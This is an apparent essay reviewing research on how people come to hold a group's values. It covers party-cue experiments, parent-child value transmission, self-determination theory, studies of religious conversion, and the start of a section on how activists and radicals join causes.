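The best-known support for the claim that people find their reasons afterwards comes from experiments on party loyalty. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave 72 liberal and conservative students a made-up news report about a welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with food stamps, housing subsidies and full medical insurance. The harsh version paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with only partial medical insurance. Some students read that Democrats supported the plan and Republicans opposed it, and the rest read the reverse.

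The students favored whichever plan their party backed. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the harsh plan 5.70 on average when Democrats backed it, but rated the generous plan 3.75 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated the generous plan 6.13 when Republicans backed it and the harsh plan 3.00 when Democrats did.

In a second study, liberals who saw no party label could tell the welfare plans apart and preferred the generous one, by 4.75 to 3.31. When the labels attributed the harsh plan to Democrats and the generous one to Republicans, liberals preferred the harsh plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Liberals who considered themselves well informed about welfare followed the party as much as the others did. In a third study, conservatives who saw party labels remembered about as many details of the plans as those who did not, so they were not skimming the report for the label.

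In his fourth study, Cohen examined the reasons people gave for their positions. He showed 49 liberal students a report on a job-training programme and asked them to write an editorial that they believed would inform policy. Of those who saw no party label, 76% wrote in favour of the programme. Of those told that Democrats opposed it, 71% wrote against it. The students told of the opposition were also more likely to describe the programme as stingy, for example as pushing poor people into menial work (54% compared with 16%). They put less weight on personal responsibility and more on helping people directly.

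The students didn't notice this influence. On a seven-point scale, they rated the effect of party lawmakers' views at 3.43 on themselves, 5.24 on other Democrats at their school and 5.61 on Republicans. If people can miss a group's influence within a single session, a convert's memory of being persuaded by a book or an argument is weak evidence against the belonging view.

Cohen thought that the party's position changed how students saw the programme and that they then judged what they saw, rather than conforming first and inventing excuses afterwards. His figures fit this account, because the party's position had no remaining effect once he controlled for how liberal the programme seemed, what students thought about it and which values they stressed. But the same pattern could have appeared if students had made up their minds first and then chosen reasons to match.

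### Party labels as information

A party's support is also evidence about a policy. A liberal who trusts Democratic lawmakers to share her aims may reasonably infer that their plan has merits the news report left out. Much of what looks like loyalty in Cohen's studies could then be informational influence. Cohen argued that people treat their group's judgment as a sign of whether a policy fits values they share. Because students learned both parties' positions together, his design also can't separate following one's own party from rejecting the other.

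If party labels stand in for missing information, they should matter less when people learn more about a policy. In an experiment summarized by LSE (2019), Democrats favored whichever of sales or income taxes their party backed, until the researchers told them that sales taxes fall hardest on the poor. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party labels, but getting them to think harder did not.

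These results count against the strongest version of the belonging view, because facts about a tax should hardly matter if people follow their party only to stay in good standing. But Cohen's students had a good deal of information about the welfare plans and still followed the party label. Facts about a policy can also work partly as a group signal, since a Democrat who learns that a tax hurts the poor can infer what other Democrats probably think of it.

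### Conformity in the laboratory and adopted values

Critics can also object that none of these people adopted a value. They changed only a rating of a face or an opinion of an invented welfare plan, and the change may not last. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, estimate that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown that party labels influence opinions. But an opinion recorded minutes after someone reads a label is poor evidence of what that person will think a year later.

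Public compliance can't fully explain these results, however. In an extra study, Cohen asked 29 liberals to seal their answers in unmarked envelopes and drop them in a box. Their support for the generous plan still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it.

A more serious problem is that Cohen's students seem to have kept their values. The liberals who opposed job training did so in the name of helping the poor, which they cared about before the study. Their party's position changed which policy seemed to serve that aim, and how much weight they gave that aim against personal responsibility. This is a smaller change than coming to hold a value they once found foreign.

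Defenders of the belonging view can answer that no hour-long experiment could produce such a change, and that a newcomer to a close group receives approval and disapproval thousands of times. This is reasonable, but it means the experiments test only single steps, and the process as a whole remains theoretical. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model offers a way to test the whole process. In their simulations, the internal model's error fell about tenfold each time the amount of feedback doubled. If people learn values in a similar way, those who leave a group early should keep a more distorted version of its values than those who leave after many years.

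## The view that understanding and attachment do different jobs

On the two-step view, people adopt a value by perceiving it accurately and then accepting it, and these steps have different causes. Clear and consistent messages help people perceive a value. Affection for the people who hold it, and freedom to decide for oneself, help people accept it. This would explain why a scholar can understand a group's values without wanting to share them, and why a newcomer who wants to share them can still get them wrong.

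Most of the evidence comes from families. Children don't choose their parents, so this research avoids one of the selection problems in studies of converts and recruits. It has other problems because parents and children share genes and surroundings and influence each other, as *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (Knafo, Barni and Schwartz) points out. Children also grow up with their parents' values, while converts adopt values they once found foreign.

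### A model of how children take on values

Psychologists used to argue mainly about which kind of discipline, such as reasoning with children or using power over them, works best. Grusec and Goodnow (1994) proposed in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* that discipline works only if the child perceives the parent's message accurately and then accepts it.

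Suppose a girl takes her brother's bicycle without asking, and her father makes her apologize. He wants her to respect other people's property, but she may think he is taking her brother's side. If so, she has missed the message, however much she loves her father. If she understands the message, three things make her more likely to accept it: she thinks his reaction was appropriate, she is motivated to accept his position, and she feels that the value is her own idea. Her affection for him most directly affects her motivation. If he shouts, he might make his message very clear but also make her less willing to accept it.

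The 1994 commentary *Beyond Cognition* argued that the model best suits middle childhood and adolescence, because younger children also learn through emotional reactions that involve less thought. This limitation matters less for adults who join a group, since they can think about what its members tell them.

### What predicts accuracy and acceptance

In *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values*, Knafo and Schwartz (2003) asked 547 Israeli adolescents which values their parents wanted them to hold, and compared the answers with what the parents said. Adolescents were more accurate when their parents agreed with each other, and less accurate when they perceived conflict over values. This fits the two-step view. But adolescents with warm and responsive parents were also more accurate, so warmth may help adolescents perceive values as well as accept them.

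In *Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents*, Knafo and Schwartz (2012) found that adolescents who identified with their parents were more likely to accept the values they thought their parents wanted for them. But identification was associated with actual similarity only when the adolescents perceived their mothers' values accurately. Those who misperceived them may have accepted values their mothers didn't hold.

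Two other studies suggest that accuracy and acceptance have partly different causes. *Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence* (Knafo and Schwartz, 2004) studied 267 adolescents. Those who were exploring or had explored different identities perceived their parents' values more accurately, and those who had committed to an identity were more accepting of the values they perceived. *Value transmission in the family* (Barni, Ranieri and colleagues, 2011) studied 381 Italian families. Adolescents were more accepting of their parents' values when they felt close to their parents, had more support for making their own choices, and thought their parents agreed with each other. Whether the parents actually agreed was not related to acceptance.

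The clearest test concerns political parties. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, used two American surveys that recorded people's party affiliation, their parents' affiliation, and what they believed their parents' affiliation to be. In a 1988 survey, 46.5% of people knew their mother's affiliation and shared it, while 23.3% knew it and rejected it. Another 18.5% were wrong about her affiliation and adopted the one they thought she had, and 11.7% were wrong and rejected the one they thought she had. People who were right about their mother's affiliation therefore adopted it 67% of the time, and people who were wrong adopted the one they thought she had 61% of the time.

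In a survey from the 2000s, people judged their mother's affiliation more accurately if the adults at home had often talked about politics, but they were not significantly more likely to adopt it. The 1988 survey included a 12-point measure of parental support, based on whether parents listened, understood, and would lend a few hundred dollars. Support had no significant effect on accuracy, but it increased adoption. Seeing their mother as one step more Democratic on a five-point scale multiplied people's odds of giving a more Democratic answer about themselves by about 1.5 if they reported no support, and by about 3.2 if they reported the most.

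Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, found the same pattern in 4,852 parent–child pairs. Politics in the home improved how accurately children perceived their parents' values but not their motivation to adopt them, while closeness increased motivation but not accuracy. This is only a partial replication because two of the three datasets were ones Hatemi and Ojeda had used before, as their 2022 correction to the article shows.

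The direction of influence in these findings may also be reversed. Stattin and Kim (2018), in *Both parents and adolescents project their own values*, studied 518 pairs of parents and adolescents and found that both sides misjudged each other's values and tended to assume the other shared their own. If people who feel close to their parents do this more, they will seem to have adopted their parents' politics when they have only imagined that their parents agree with them. Many of the people who seemed to adopt a mistaken idea of their mother's affiliation may have done this. To rule it out, researchers would need to record what children think their parents value, then see whether the children's own values move toward it.

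The studies also differ on warmth. Children in warmer families were more accurate about their parents' values, but not about their parents' party. One possible reason is that a child can pick up a parent's party from a remark about an election, while a parent's priorities among many values are harder to work out. Children in warm families may have more of the conversations that reveal those priorities.

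### Taking in a value and making it one's own

Acceptance also comes in degrees. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people need autonomy, competence and good relationships, and that they internalize values more fully when their surroundings meet these needs. *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard and Autonomy Support* describes three forms of internalization. Consider a woman who prays every day after joining a religious community:

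- **Introjected:** she feels compelled to pray, and her self-esteem depends on it.
- **Identified:** she thinks prayer is important, even when she finds it dull.
- **Integrated:** she thinks prayer is important, and it fits with the rest of what she cares about.

The theory counts only the identified and integrated forms as autonomous. ("Identified" here doesn't mean the same as Kelman's "identification", which depends on a relationship.)

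Introjection complicates the test of whether a value guides people when nobody is watching. Assor, Roth and Deci (2004) discuss an older theory that children whose parents make affection depend on good behaviour develop an anxiety that controls them even when their parents are away. Such a child behaves well when alone but hasn't made the value her own. The man in the commune who feels ashamed when he throws something out could be in the same position. Private behaviour is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that someone has adopted a value.

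How people feel about a value may help tell these cases apart. Knafo and Assor, in *Motivation for agreement with parental values*, studied 399 young Israeli adults and 131 adolescents. Those who agreed with their parents' values for autonomous reasons reported greater well-being, while those who agreed because they felt pressured reported more guilt and agitation.

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tested the theory by giving people a boring task. They varied whether the experimenter gave a good reason for doing it, acknowledged that people might not enjoy it, and presented it as a choice instead of applying pressure. They then looked at whether people continued when they were free to stop. All three kinds of support promoted internalization. Some people given little support still continued, but their behaviour looked more like introjection, because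 those who continued longer did not feel freer or enjoy the task more.

The experiment is good evidence that the way someone presents a request affects how people take it in, since the researchers controlled the presentation. But doing a dull task for longer is a small change compared with adopting a value. The experiment also didn't vary friendship, so it can't show whether people need a bond before they accept a value.

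Under self-determination theory, good reasons and good relationships both matter, so it partly supports both rival views. But it conflicts with the simplest belonging view about approval, because approval that depends on obedience should lead more often to compulsion and guilt than to a value people endorse.

### Three things a friend can do

When someone changes their mind after making a friend, it is tempting to credit the friendship. But a friend can affect a person's values in at least three ways:

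- **Information:** the friend explains the value, or shows what living by it is like.
- **Credibility:** the person takes the friend's views more seriously because the friend seems honest or well informed.
- **Pressure:** the person fears losing the friend, or wants to please them.

Only pressure works purely through belonging. Information and credibility both help people judge whether a value is worth holding, so they are closer to informational influence. Adrianne Black's friends, who brought her better studies and also mattered to her, may have influenced her in all three ways.

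Most studies of families can't separate these effects. In the American Sociological Association's *More Than Half of 'Children' Misperceive or Reject Parents' Political Party Affiliations* (2015), Hatemi says parental support has its effect because it gives people a sense of belonging and leads them to imitate those they are close to. This may be right, but people may also trust the judgment of parents who listen to and understand them. *Why Some Adolescents Are Open To Their Parents' Political Communication* provides some evidence that credibility matters. Among adolescents whose parents knew a lot about politics, only those who recognized this were open to their parents' political influence.

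Researchers could separate the effects of information, credibility and pressure by changing one at a time. If the same explanation works equally well from a stranger, information is enough. If a friend persuades people only on subjects the friend knows about, credibility matters. If people drop the value when they are sure the friend will never find out, they were responding to pressure.

### Costly acts as evidence of sincerity

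The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people judge credibility partly by what others do. Someone can easily profess a belief they don't hold and gain by persuading others of it. Learners can protect themselves by looking for what Henrich called credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that would be too burdensome for someone who didn't hold the belief. For example, a preacher who praises poverty and gives away his savings is more convincing than one who praises it while living in a mansion. The theory could help explain why religions include fasting, sacrifice, lavish gifts and even martyrdom.

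Research on parents fits this idea. Knafo and Schwartz (2012) found that adolescents accepted their parents' values less when they saw a gap between what their parents said and did. Yu, Assor and Liu (2014) summarize evidence that young people internalize values, including religious ones, more autonomously when they see their parents show the worth of those values in their own lives. Assor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 105 adolescents and found that those with such parents saw parental warnings as more supportive and reacted to them less defiantly.

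All of this evidence is correlational. Making a sacrifice for a belief is evidence of sincerity, but even a martyr's belief may be false. The sacrifice can also show loyalty to a group, so a newcomer may copy it to gain acceptance rather than because it makes the belief more convincing. Knafo and Schwartz (2008) report in *Accounting for Parent–Child Value Congruence* that parents and children tend to agree more about religious values than about most others. Displays of sacrifice could explain this, but so could the approval children receive from a religious community.

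### What each view predicts

The three views disagree most about people who have only understanding or only attachment. In the table, attachment means an emotional bond with people who hold the value.

| Case | Understanding view | Belonging view | Two-step view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding with attachment | Adoption is likely if the reasons are good | Adoption is likely | Adoption is likely |
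| Understanding alone | Adoption is about as likely as with attachment | Adoption is unlikely | Adoption is much less likely than with attachment |
| Attachment alone | Adoption is unlikely | People adopt whatever the group rewards | People adopt what they think the group values, which may be wrong |
| Neither | Adoption is unlikely | Adoption is unlikely | Adoption is unlikely |

Committed converts and recruits usually have both understanding and attachment by the time researchers meet them, so researchers can't use their stories to decide between the views. More useful cases are people who have mostly one or the other, such as scholars who study a group from a distance and newcomers who love a group but know little about its beliefs. The belonging and two-step views may also be hard to tell apart among long-standing members, because years of approval and disapproval can teach people what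 a group really values.

Critics can object that the two-step view fits any result. If someone understands a value but doesn't adopt it, a defender can say that they didn't accept it, which only restates the result. In the meat classes, for example, a defender can say that students with no close bond to a vegetarian accepted the argument because it fitted values they already held. That explanation supports the theory only if researchers measure those values beforehand and predict which students will change.

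Some findings would count against the two-step view. If people randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar outlook from friends or from strangers understood it equally well and adopted it at the same rate, attachment would have no separate effect. If newcomers with close friends in a group came to hold its actual values while still unable to say what those values were, accurate understanding would be unnecessary. The view would also be weakened if warmth improved accuracy as much as acceptance, and the 2003 study by Knafo and Schwartz offers slight evidence that it does.

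The two-step view also predicts that people perceive a value before they accept it. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann's work on religious practice suggests that they may instead commit first and understand later. Arie Kruglanski's model of radicalization, which combines personal needs, a movement's narrative and its social network, allows either order. If people usually start living by a group's values before they can describe them accurately, the two-step view has the order wrong, even if understanding and attachment both matter.

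## Religious conversion: whether friendship comes before belief

Religious conversion is a good test of whether people understand values before accepting them, because sociologists have observed some converts from their first weeks with a group. The best-known of these studies suggests that converts grow fond of a group's members while still doubting its doctrine, and come to believe it later. Later studies mostly agree that personal ties matter, but it has been harder to show how.

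### An early Unification Church group

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) studied the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church, whom they called "Mr. Chang" to hide his identity. His followers expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. A missionary they called Miss Lee brought the message to the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and later moved the group to a West Coast city. Converts typically lived together, gave their wages to the group and spent their free time recruiting. Lofland and Stark gathered most of their data between early 1962 and mid-1963 by taking part in group life and interviewing converts, their families and people who had shown interest without joining. They counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

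They concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions:

1. The person had felt acute tension for a long time, for example over an unhappy marriage or a failed ambition.
2. They saw their problems in religious terms, not psychiatric or political ones.
3. They had become a religious seeker, because conventional churches did not satisfy them.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as after moving house or failing at college.
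5. They had or formed an affective bond, a positive emotional tie, with at least one member.
6. They had no close ties outside the group, or those ties did not hold them back.
7. They had intensive contact with members, often every day.

The first six conditions were enough to make someone profess the doctrine. The seventh made that person willing to give up a job or a home for it. Lofland and Stark thought every condition was necessary and that all seven together seemed sufficient.

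The fifth condition bears most directly on the belonging view. Converts became attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or "way out". Lofland and Stark described the last stage of conversion as coming to accept one's friends' opinions. Their main example is Miss Lee herself, who converted in Korea in 1954. She recalled feeling spiritually alive among Chang's followers although she "could not agree with the message intellectually". She lived in his house because she enjoyed his company, and eventually decided that his message was true.

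Her story is weaker evidence than it looks. She told it years later, as the group's missionary. She had also been bedridden when she first went to see Chang, and then recovered. A woman who had seen visions since her teens could easily have taken her recovery as evidence that he spoke for God, whether or not she liked his company.

A graduate student called Lester provides better evidence, because he described his doubts while he still had them. He was the most intellectual of the converts and strongly attached to Miss Lee. Weeks after turning his life over to her, he told an observer that he had not fully reconciled the doctrine with his intellect, but that she kept answering his questions and he was beginning to "close the holes". His attachment came before full belief. But he also wanted answers, and attachment may have mattered mainly because it kept him asking. We can't tell from his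 case whether he would have accepted the same answers from someone he didn't care about.

Most of the early converts already knew one another. Miss Lee first won over a housewife called Bertha. Two of Bertha's friends followed, then the husband of one of them, and then his workmate. All five professed the doctrine many months before they gave their lives to it. They did that only after Miss Lee moved in with two of them and lived within a few dozen yards of the others. For 11 months, another woman resisted moving into the group's communal house. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

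Lofland and Stark treated such deeds as the sign of a total convert. Deeds are better evidence than words, but people in a communal house are rarely alone, so a resident who hands over her wages and recruits every evening may have adopted the group's values or may be doing what everyone around her expects.

The converts also held some of the group's beliefs before they met it. All of them thought that spirits intervened in the world and that everyone was on earth for a purpose. The group's doctrine added detail to these beliefs, which resembles what Kelman called internalization. Many other unusual religious groups could have done the same, but Lofland and Stark thought this one's advantage was mostly that its members were present and able to make friends with the converts. If so, earlier beliefs made these people receptive to a certain kind of religion, and friendships determined which group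 they joined.

Lofland and Stark built the model from the same converts it was meant to explain, which is a logical weakness. To show that the seven conditions were sufficient, they would have needed to find everyone who met all seven and check that all of them had converted. They did notice that some people with a suitable background met members and never joined, and that quite a few romantic attachments to members did not lead to conversion.

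### A test on an American Buddhist movement

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, the American branch of a Japanese Buddhist movement. Its members chanted to a sacred scroll to obtain spiritual and material benefits. Unlike Moon's followers, they did not have to live communally, and the movement tried to appear respectable. Snow took part in one of its local cells for a year and a half as a nominal convert. He and Phillips also used interviews with 15 core members and a random sample of 504 testimonies published in the movement's newspaper between 1966 and 1974.

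Of the 15 most active members of Snow's cell, 13 had joined through someone they already knew: ten through friends or acquaintances, two through a spouse and one through another relative. Strangers had recruited the other two. In the 330 testimonies that contained enough information, friends had recruited 58% of the converts and relatives 24%, for a total of 82%. If strangers had recruited everyone in the other 174 testimonies, the total would fall to 54%, still a majority.

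Tension explained conversion less well. The converts reported about three personal problems each on average, and 69% mentioned a spiritual one such as a lack of purpose. But problems were common among other Americans too. In a 1957 national survey, 75% reported trouble raising their children and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Several converts also said they realized how unhappy they had been only after joining. One man recalled thinking he was "pretty cool" until he chanted and saw that his life was dead. If people learn through conversion to remember their past as miserable, that misery may not have led them to convert.

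Only 22% of the converts in the usable testimonies had been religious seekers or had seen their problems in religious terms, so neither could be necessary for conversion. It was harder to judge whether a turning point was necessary. About 72% mentioned an event that might qualify, such as losing a job, getting divorced or being drafted, but such events are common, and almost any period of life can look like a turning point afterwards. When converts spoke of a turning point, they usually meant a moment after joining, such as when the movement's president waved in one woman's direction at a convention.

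Converts did not need to lose their other friends either. The movement taught that people's troubles came from their own past actions, so some converts stopped blaming their parents or roommates and got on better with them. Members also had a reason to keep outside friends, who were potential recruits.

Snow and Phillips found support for only two of the conditions, a bond with a member and intensive contact. Each newcomer had a junior leader, typically the person who had recruited them, who answered questions, visited them at home to help them chant correctly and took them to meetings. The movement warned these leaders that a newcomer who lost this link would probably drift away. Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion to any group is very unlikely without emotional bonds and intensive contact.

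Their figures don't fully support that conclusion. The testimonies came mainly from committed members, and the newspaper printed them partly to attract recruits. The claim that the 18% recruited by strangers converted only after forming a bond is based on Snow's acquaintance with such people, not on a count. The recruitment figures are probably more reliable than those on tension, though, because people can remember who took them to a meeting more easily than how unhappy they were at the time.

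### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared case studies of ten groups, including Hare Krishna, the Mormons, a group that followed two prophets of a UFO landing, and the two groups above. They chose these ten because each study reported enough to check all seven conditions. They put little trust in the evidence on tension, religious outlook and turning points, partly because so much of it came from converts looking back. The table shows their results alongside those for Nichiren Shoshu.

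| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu | The ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Acute tension | Common, but perhaps a product of conversion | Set aside |
| Religious view of problems | 22% | Set aside |
| Religious seeking | 22% | Found in six |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned a possible one | Set aside |
| Bond with a member | 82% joined through a friend or relative | Found in eight |
| Weak outside ties | Not needed, and ties sometimes grew stronger | Found in six |
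| Intensive contact | Essential, according to Snow's observations | Found in nine, with no evidence for the Mormons |

Weak outside ties mattered mainly in groups that the public looked down on and that demanded a new way of life. Friends and relatives are more likely to object to such groups, and a convert may have to choose between them and the group. *Diffusion of Islam in the United States* (2020) similarly notes that a person who leaves a majority religion for a minority one may lose friends and be rejected by relatives just when a new identity most needs support.

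The two groups without affective bonds were the Mormons and the UFO group. Greil and Rudy doubted that either was a case of conversion. The Mormon study had shown only that people joined the church, not that their outlook changed, and the UFO group's recruits already held most of its beliefs. This reasoning was not circular, because Greil and Rudy classified the groups by whether members had moved to a radically different view of the world, not by whether they had bonds. All five groups whose members had made this change showed affective bonds, compared with three of the other five.

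The belonging view predicts this pattern, but five groups is a very small sample, and classifying them involved a lot of judgment. The evidence on intensive contact is also weaker than it seems. Greil and Rudy counted the UFO group as having intensive contact because it demanded total commitment, even though it discouraged close contact between members. They also warned against treating all members of a group as if they had changed in the same way, a problem that affects their own comparison too.

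Every study that relies on converts' stories faces a deeper problem. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, asks how sociologists can use a story to explain a conversion if the conversion shaped the story. He also considers whether they have mistaken the elements that any narrative needs for stages of conversion. A satisfying story often includes trouble, a search and a turning point, which are three of the seven conditions. A bond with a member is less open to this doubt because other people can confirm that the friendship existed.

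### Who hears the message and who accepts it

People usually hear about a small religious group from someone they know. So if most converts joined through friends, that may show only who heard the message, not why some of them accepted it.

A study of converts alone can't show whether people are more likely to accept a group's message from friends or relatives than from strangers, because it leaves out everyone who heard the message and declined. Suppose 1,000 people hear about a group, 820 from friends or relatives and 180 from strangers, and one in ten accepts in each case. The group gains 82 converts through friends and relatives and 18 through strangers, the proportions that Snow and Phillips found, although friendship made nobody more likely to accept. If 500 people had heard from each source and the group had gained the same converts, the acceptance rate would have been 16.4% for people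 who heard from friends or relatives and 3.6% for people who heard from strangers. The first rate is about four and a half times the second.

*Networks and Religion*, Everton's review of research on the subject, describes a 1980 study by Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, who found that most social movements recruit through personal ties. The only exception was Hare Krishna, which required members to cut their ties with outsiders and so left them with no outside friends to recruit. This suggests that how people are recruited depends partly on whom the members know. The group still gained converts, so prior friendship is not necessary for conversion, although recruits may form bonds once they arrive.

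Even if friends raise the rate of acceptance, belonging may not be the reason. Snow and Phillips thought a bond could give a newcomer information about the movement and make its message more credible, as well as increase the pressure to consider it.

According to Everton's summary of Stark and Bainbridge (1980), people were much more likely to join the Mormon church if they had first made friends with Mormons. A blog post, also called *Networks and Religion* (2014), reports that Mormons received instructions to befriend outsiders first, to avoid or play down religion while doing so, and to mention their church only later. Stark and Bainbridge concluded that ordinary members did most of the recruiting by forming close friendships, and that missionaries did much less.

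If following those instructions raises the rate of conversion, that is stronger evidence than a count of converts' friends. But selection can still affect the result. Members probably befriend people they like and bring up religion with those who seem open to it, whereas a missionary who knocks on every door meets many people who would have refused anyone.

The same researchers also studied a doomsday group, where differences in exposure matter less because everyone had already joined. Of the members directly related to the leaders, 14% left, compared with 25% of those related only to the leaders' relatives and about two thirds of those with no family in the group. Family ties evidently helped keep people in. They may have supported belief, or made leaving so hard that doubters stayed.

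Comparing joiners with people who did not join is more informative. Max Heirich (1977) compared people who had become involved in the Catholic Pentecostal movement with a matched sample of people who had not. Many of those involved reported high levels of stress, but according to Greil and Rudy, the comparison group did not differ significantly. If Heirich had studied only those involved, stress would have looked like an explanation. Attendance at Mass, his measure of earlier religious conditioning, did not explain involvement either. Snow and Phillips include his study among those that point to the importance of intensive contact. But by the same standard, friendship explains conversion only if people who joined had more or closer ties to members than similar people who had the chance to join and did not.

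Mark Galanter (1980) came closer to holding exposure constant by studying people who attended a Unification Church workshop, all of whom had chosen to come and had a chance to meet members and hear the doctrine. Greil and Rudy report that those who joined had stronger needs for affiliation and fewer affiliations outside the group than those who did not. This is some of the best evidence for the belonging view in research on conversion. Baumeister and Leary's theory would predict this result, since it holds that people need new bonds less once they have enough. But outside ties may also have worked through information, because a guest with many friends has more people to point out that the doctrine is implausible.

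Galanter's results also offer some support for the role of tension. Workshop participants scored lower on a scale of well-being than a matched group of non-members. He measured this during conversion, so the result doesn't depend on converts' later memories, but it can't by itself explain why some participants joined and others left.

Eileen Barker (1981) studied the Unification Church in Britain and compared converts with other people who had attended a workshop and with a control group that had no connection to the church. According to Greil and Rudy, she found several differences in how converts thought and felt. Friendly members and a chance to hear the doctrine were therefore not enough to convert everyone. What people were like beforehand also mattered, which fits both the understanding view and the two-step view. The belonging view can explain the people who left only if they were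 less in need of company, less attached to the members they met or more attached to people elsewhere.

### Joining a group and believing its doctrine

Much of this research measures membership, which is not the same as belief. Greil and Rudy complained that many studies of conversion are studies of recruitment, because the researchers assumed that anyone who joined a group had changed their view of the world. Robert Balch found that even active members of the UFO group continued to doubt its leaders' claims.

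Some people commit themselves before they understand what they have joined. J. Stillson Judah suggested that people could become committed to taking part in Hare Krishna long before they grasped or accepted its ideology. Elmer, the last of Miss Lee's early converts, said that when he met her he wanted to unite with her although he "didn't fully understand yet". Such cases are a problem for the two-step view if acceptance means accepting the group, but less of a problem if it means holding the group's particular values, since a newcomer can decide to stay first and make up their mind about each teaching later.

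Other people attend services without much commitment. Some scholars describe the Black church in the rural American South as partly involuntary, because it was so central to community life that people who stayed away risked disapproval. They predicted that reluctant members would attend just often enough to keep their standing. In a national survey of Black Americans from 1979 and 1980, which Everton discusses, 40.7% of people in the rural South attended a few times a month, compared with 20.9% outside the South. In the South, but not elsewhere, people who saw their friends more often also attended more often. The survey can't show why anyone went, but the pattern fits what Kelman called compliance.

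Friendship also seems to affect conduct more than belief. Baylor University's *Getting Pious with a Little Help From Our Friends* reports research by Samuel Stroope, who found that having a larger share of one's friends in a congregation was linked more strongly to religious behaviour than to religious beliefs. He suggested that friends at church talk about prayer requests and coming events more than about theology, and that they can see a person's behaviour but not their beliefs. The result concerns churchgoers in general rather than converts, but if it also holds for converts, a study that counts attendance or membership will overstate friendship's effect on belief.

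Hoge, Johnson and Luidens (1995) found similar evidence about why people change churches when they interviewed 500 American adults aged 33 to 42 who had grown up Presbyterian. *Religious Conversion and Switching*, from the National Study of Youth and Religion, summarizes their findings as four reasons for changing denomination: marrying someone of another faith, moving to a new area, being dissatisfied with one's church, and personal ties and influences. Two of the four are about relationships, but dissatisfaction was the reason that often went with a conversion or a renewal of commitment. People who changed because they had married or moved tended to choose another mainline Protestant church, so their beliefs may not have had to change much.

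These are people's own explanations, and Cohen's students showed how easily people miss a group's influence. A dissatisfied churchgoer may also find a new church through a friend. Still, the survey suggests that relationships can explain why people change membership without explaining why they change faith.

### Conversion without friends, and conversion by reading

Some people join religious groups without knowing anyone in them. Everton cites David Smilde's 2005 study of Venezuelan evangelicals, which found that most converts came through social ties but that other factors sometimes played a part. Vala and O'Brien (2007) argued that China's illegal house churches recruit many members from outside their existing networks. Stark and Wang (2015) gave evidence against this, reporting that 90% of rural Chinese Christians first came into contact with Christianity through relatives, neighbours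 or acquaintances. Their figure again concerns how people first heard of the religion, so it can't show why they accepted it.

The UFO group is the clearest case of recruitment without friendship. Balch and Taylor (1978) found that new recruits almost never had close ties with members before they joined, and received little social support even after deciding to join. Snow and Phillips answered that these people had not converted, because they were already seekers who believed in a hidden spiritual reality and saw joining as the next step in their search.

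This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't explain how the recruits came to believe in a hidden reality in the first place. If that was their real conversion, it happened before they met the group. Some of them may have got the belief from friends and others from books.

Reading was common among people who joined such groups. Greil and Rudy note that two thirds of the members of one occult church had read at least one book on the occult before they came across the church. Miss Lee was already absorbed in the writings of the mystic Emanuel Swedenborg before she entered a seminary at 19. Another of Lofland and Stark's converts described reading with his wife about reincarnation, the Dead Sea Scrolls and yogic meditation, and finding that each answer raised more questions. For these people, reading seems to have formed or strengthened a general outlook, while contact with members led them to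 a particular doctrine.

Reading may matter more to other converts. In 1981 Lofland, who had helped devise the original model, and Norman Skonovd proposed six types of conversion, or motifs. One is intellectual conversion, in which a person comes to believe through private study. Greil and Rudy pointed out that several of the six types could occur within the same group. A group in which most people convert through friends could therefore include a few who had read its books and become convinced before they met any members. Such people would be hard to detect in a comparison that records only whether bonds were important in the group as a whole.

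The way sociologists find converts also makes this type easy to miss. They usually go to a group's meetings or read its members' testimonies, so their samples leave out anyone who adopts a religion from books and practises it alone. Someone who reads first and then joins will soon have friends in the group, and a year later will report a close bond and frequent contact with members, just like a convert who made friends first. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to record what people believe when they first make contact and follow both those who stay and those who leave.

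## Radicalization: whether company comes before ideology

When sociologists ask activists for their whole life stories, they often find that a friend brought the person into the cause and conviction came later, even though activists often give high-minded reasons for joining. Lofland and Stark described a similar order among Moon's followers. The same may be true of people who join violent groups, but this is hard to study because few people join them and researchers seldom meet those people beforehand. Most of the evidence comes from peaceful activists, from members of extremist groups looking back, and from surveys that ask ordinary people whether political violence is justified.

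### Activists who joined before they agreed

The sociologist Ziad Munson studied how Americans become anti-abortion activists. Their experience can show whether people join a demanding moral cause before they believe in it, though peaceful activism is not radicalization.

*The Accidental Activists* (Christianity Today, 2010), a review of Munson's book, reports that he collected the life histories of 82 pro-life activists. Only 13% had approached an organization themselves because of strong convictions, and about half had been ambivalent about abortion or had supported abortion rights before they took part. According to the Climate Advocacy Lab, 23% supported abortion rights and 20% were undecided when they attended their first event. In Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, Munson says many people first went to a rally or protest with a friend, neighbour, roommate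 or relative, without really knowing what it was about.

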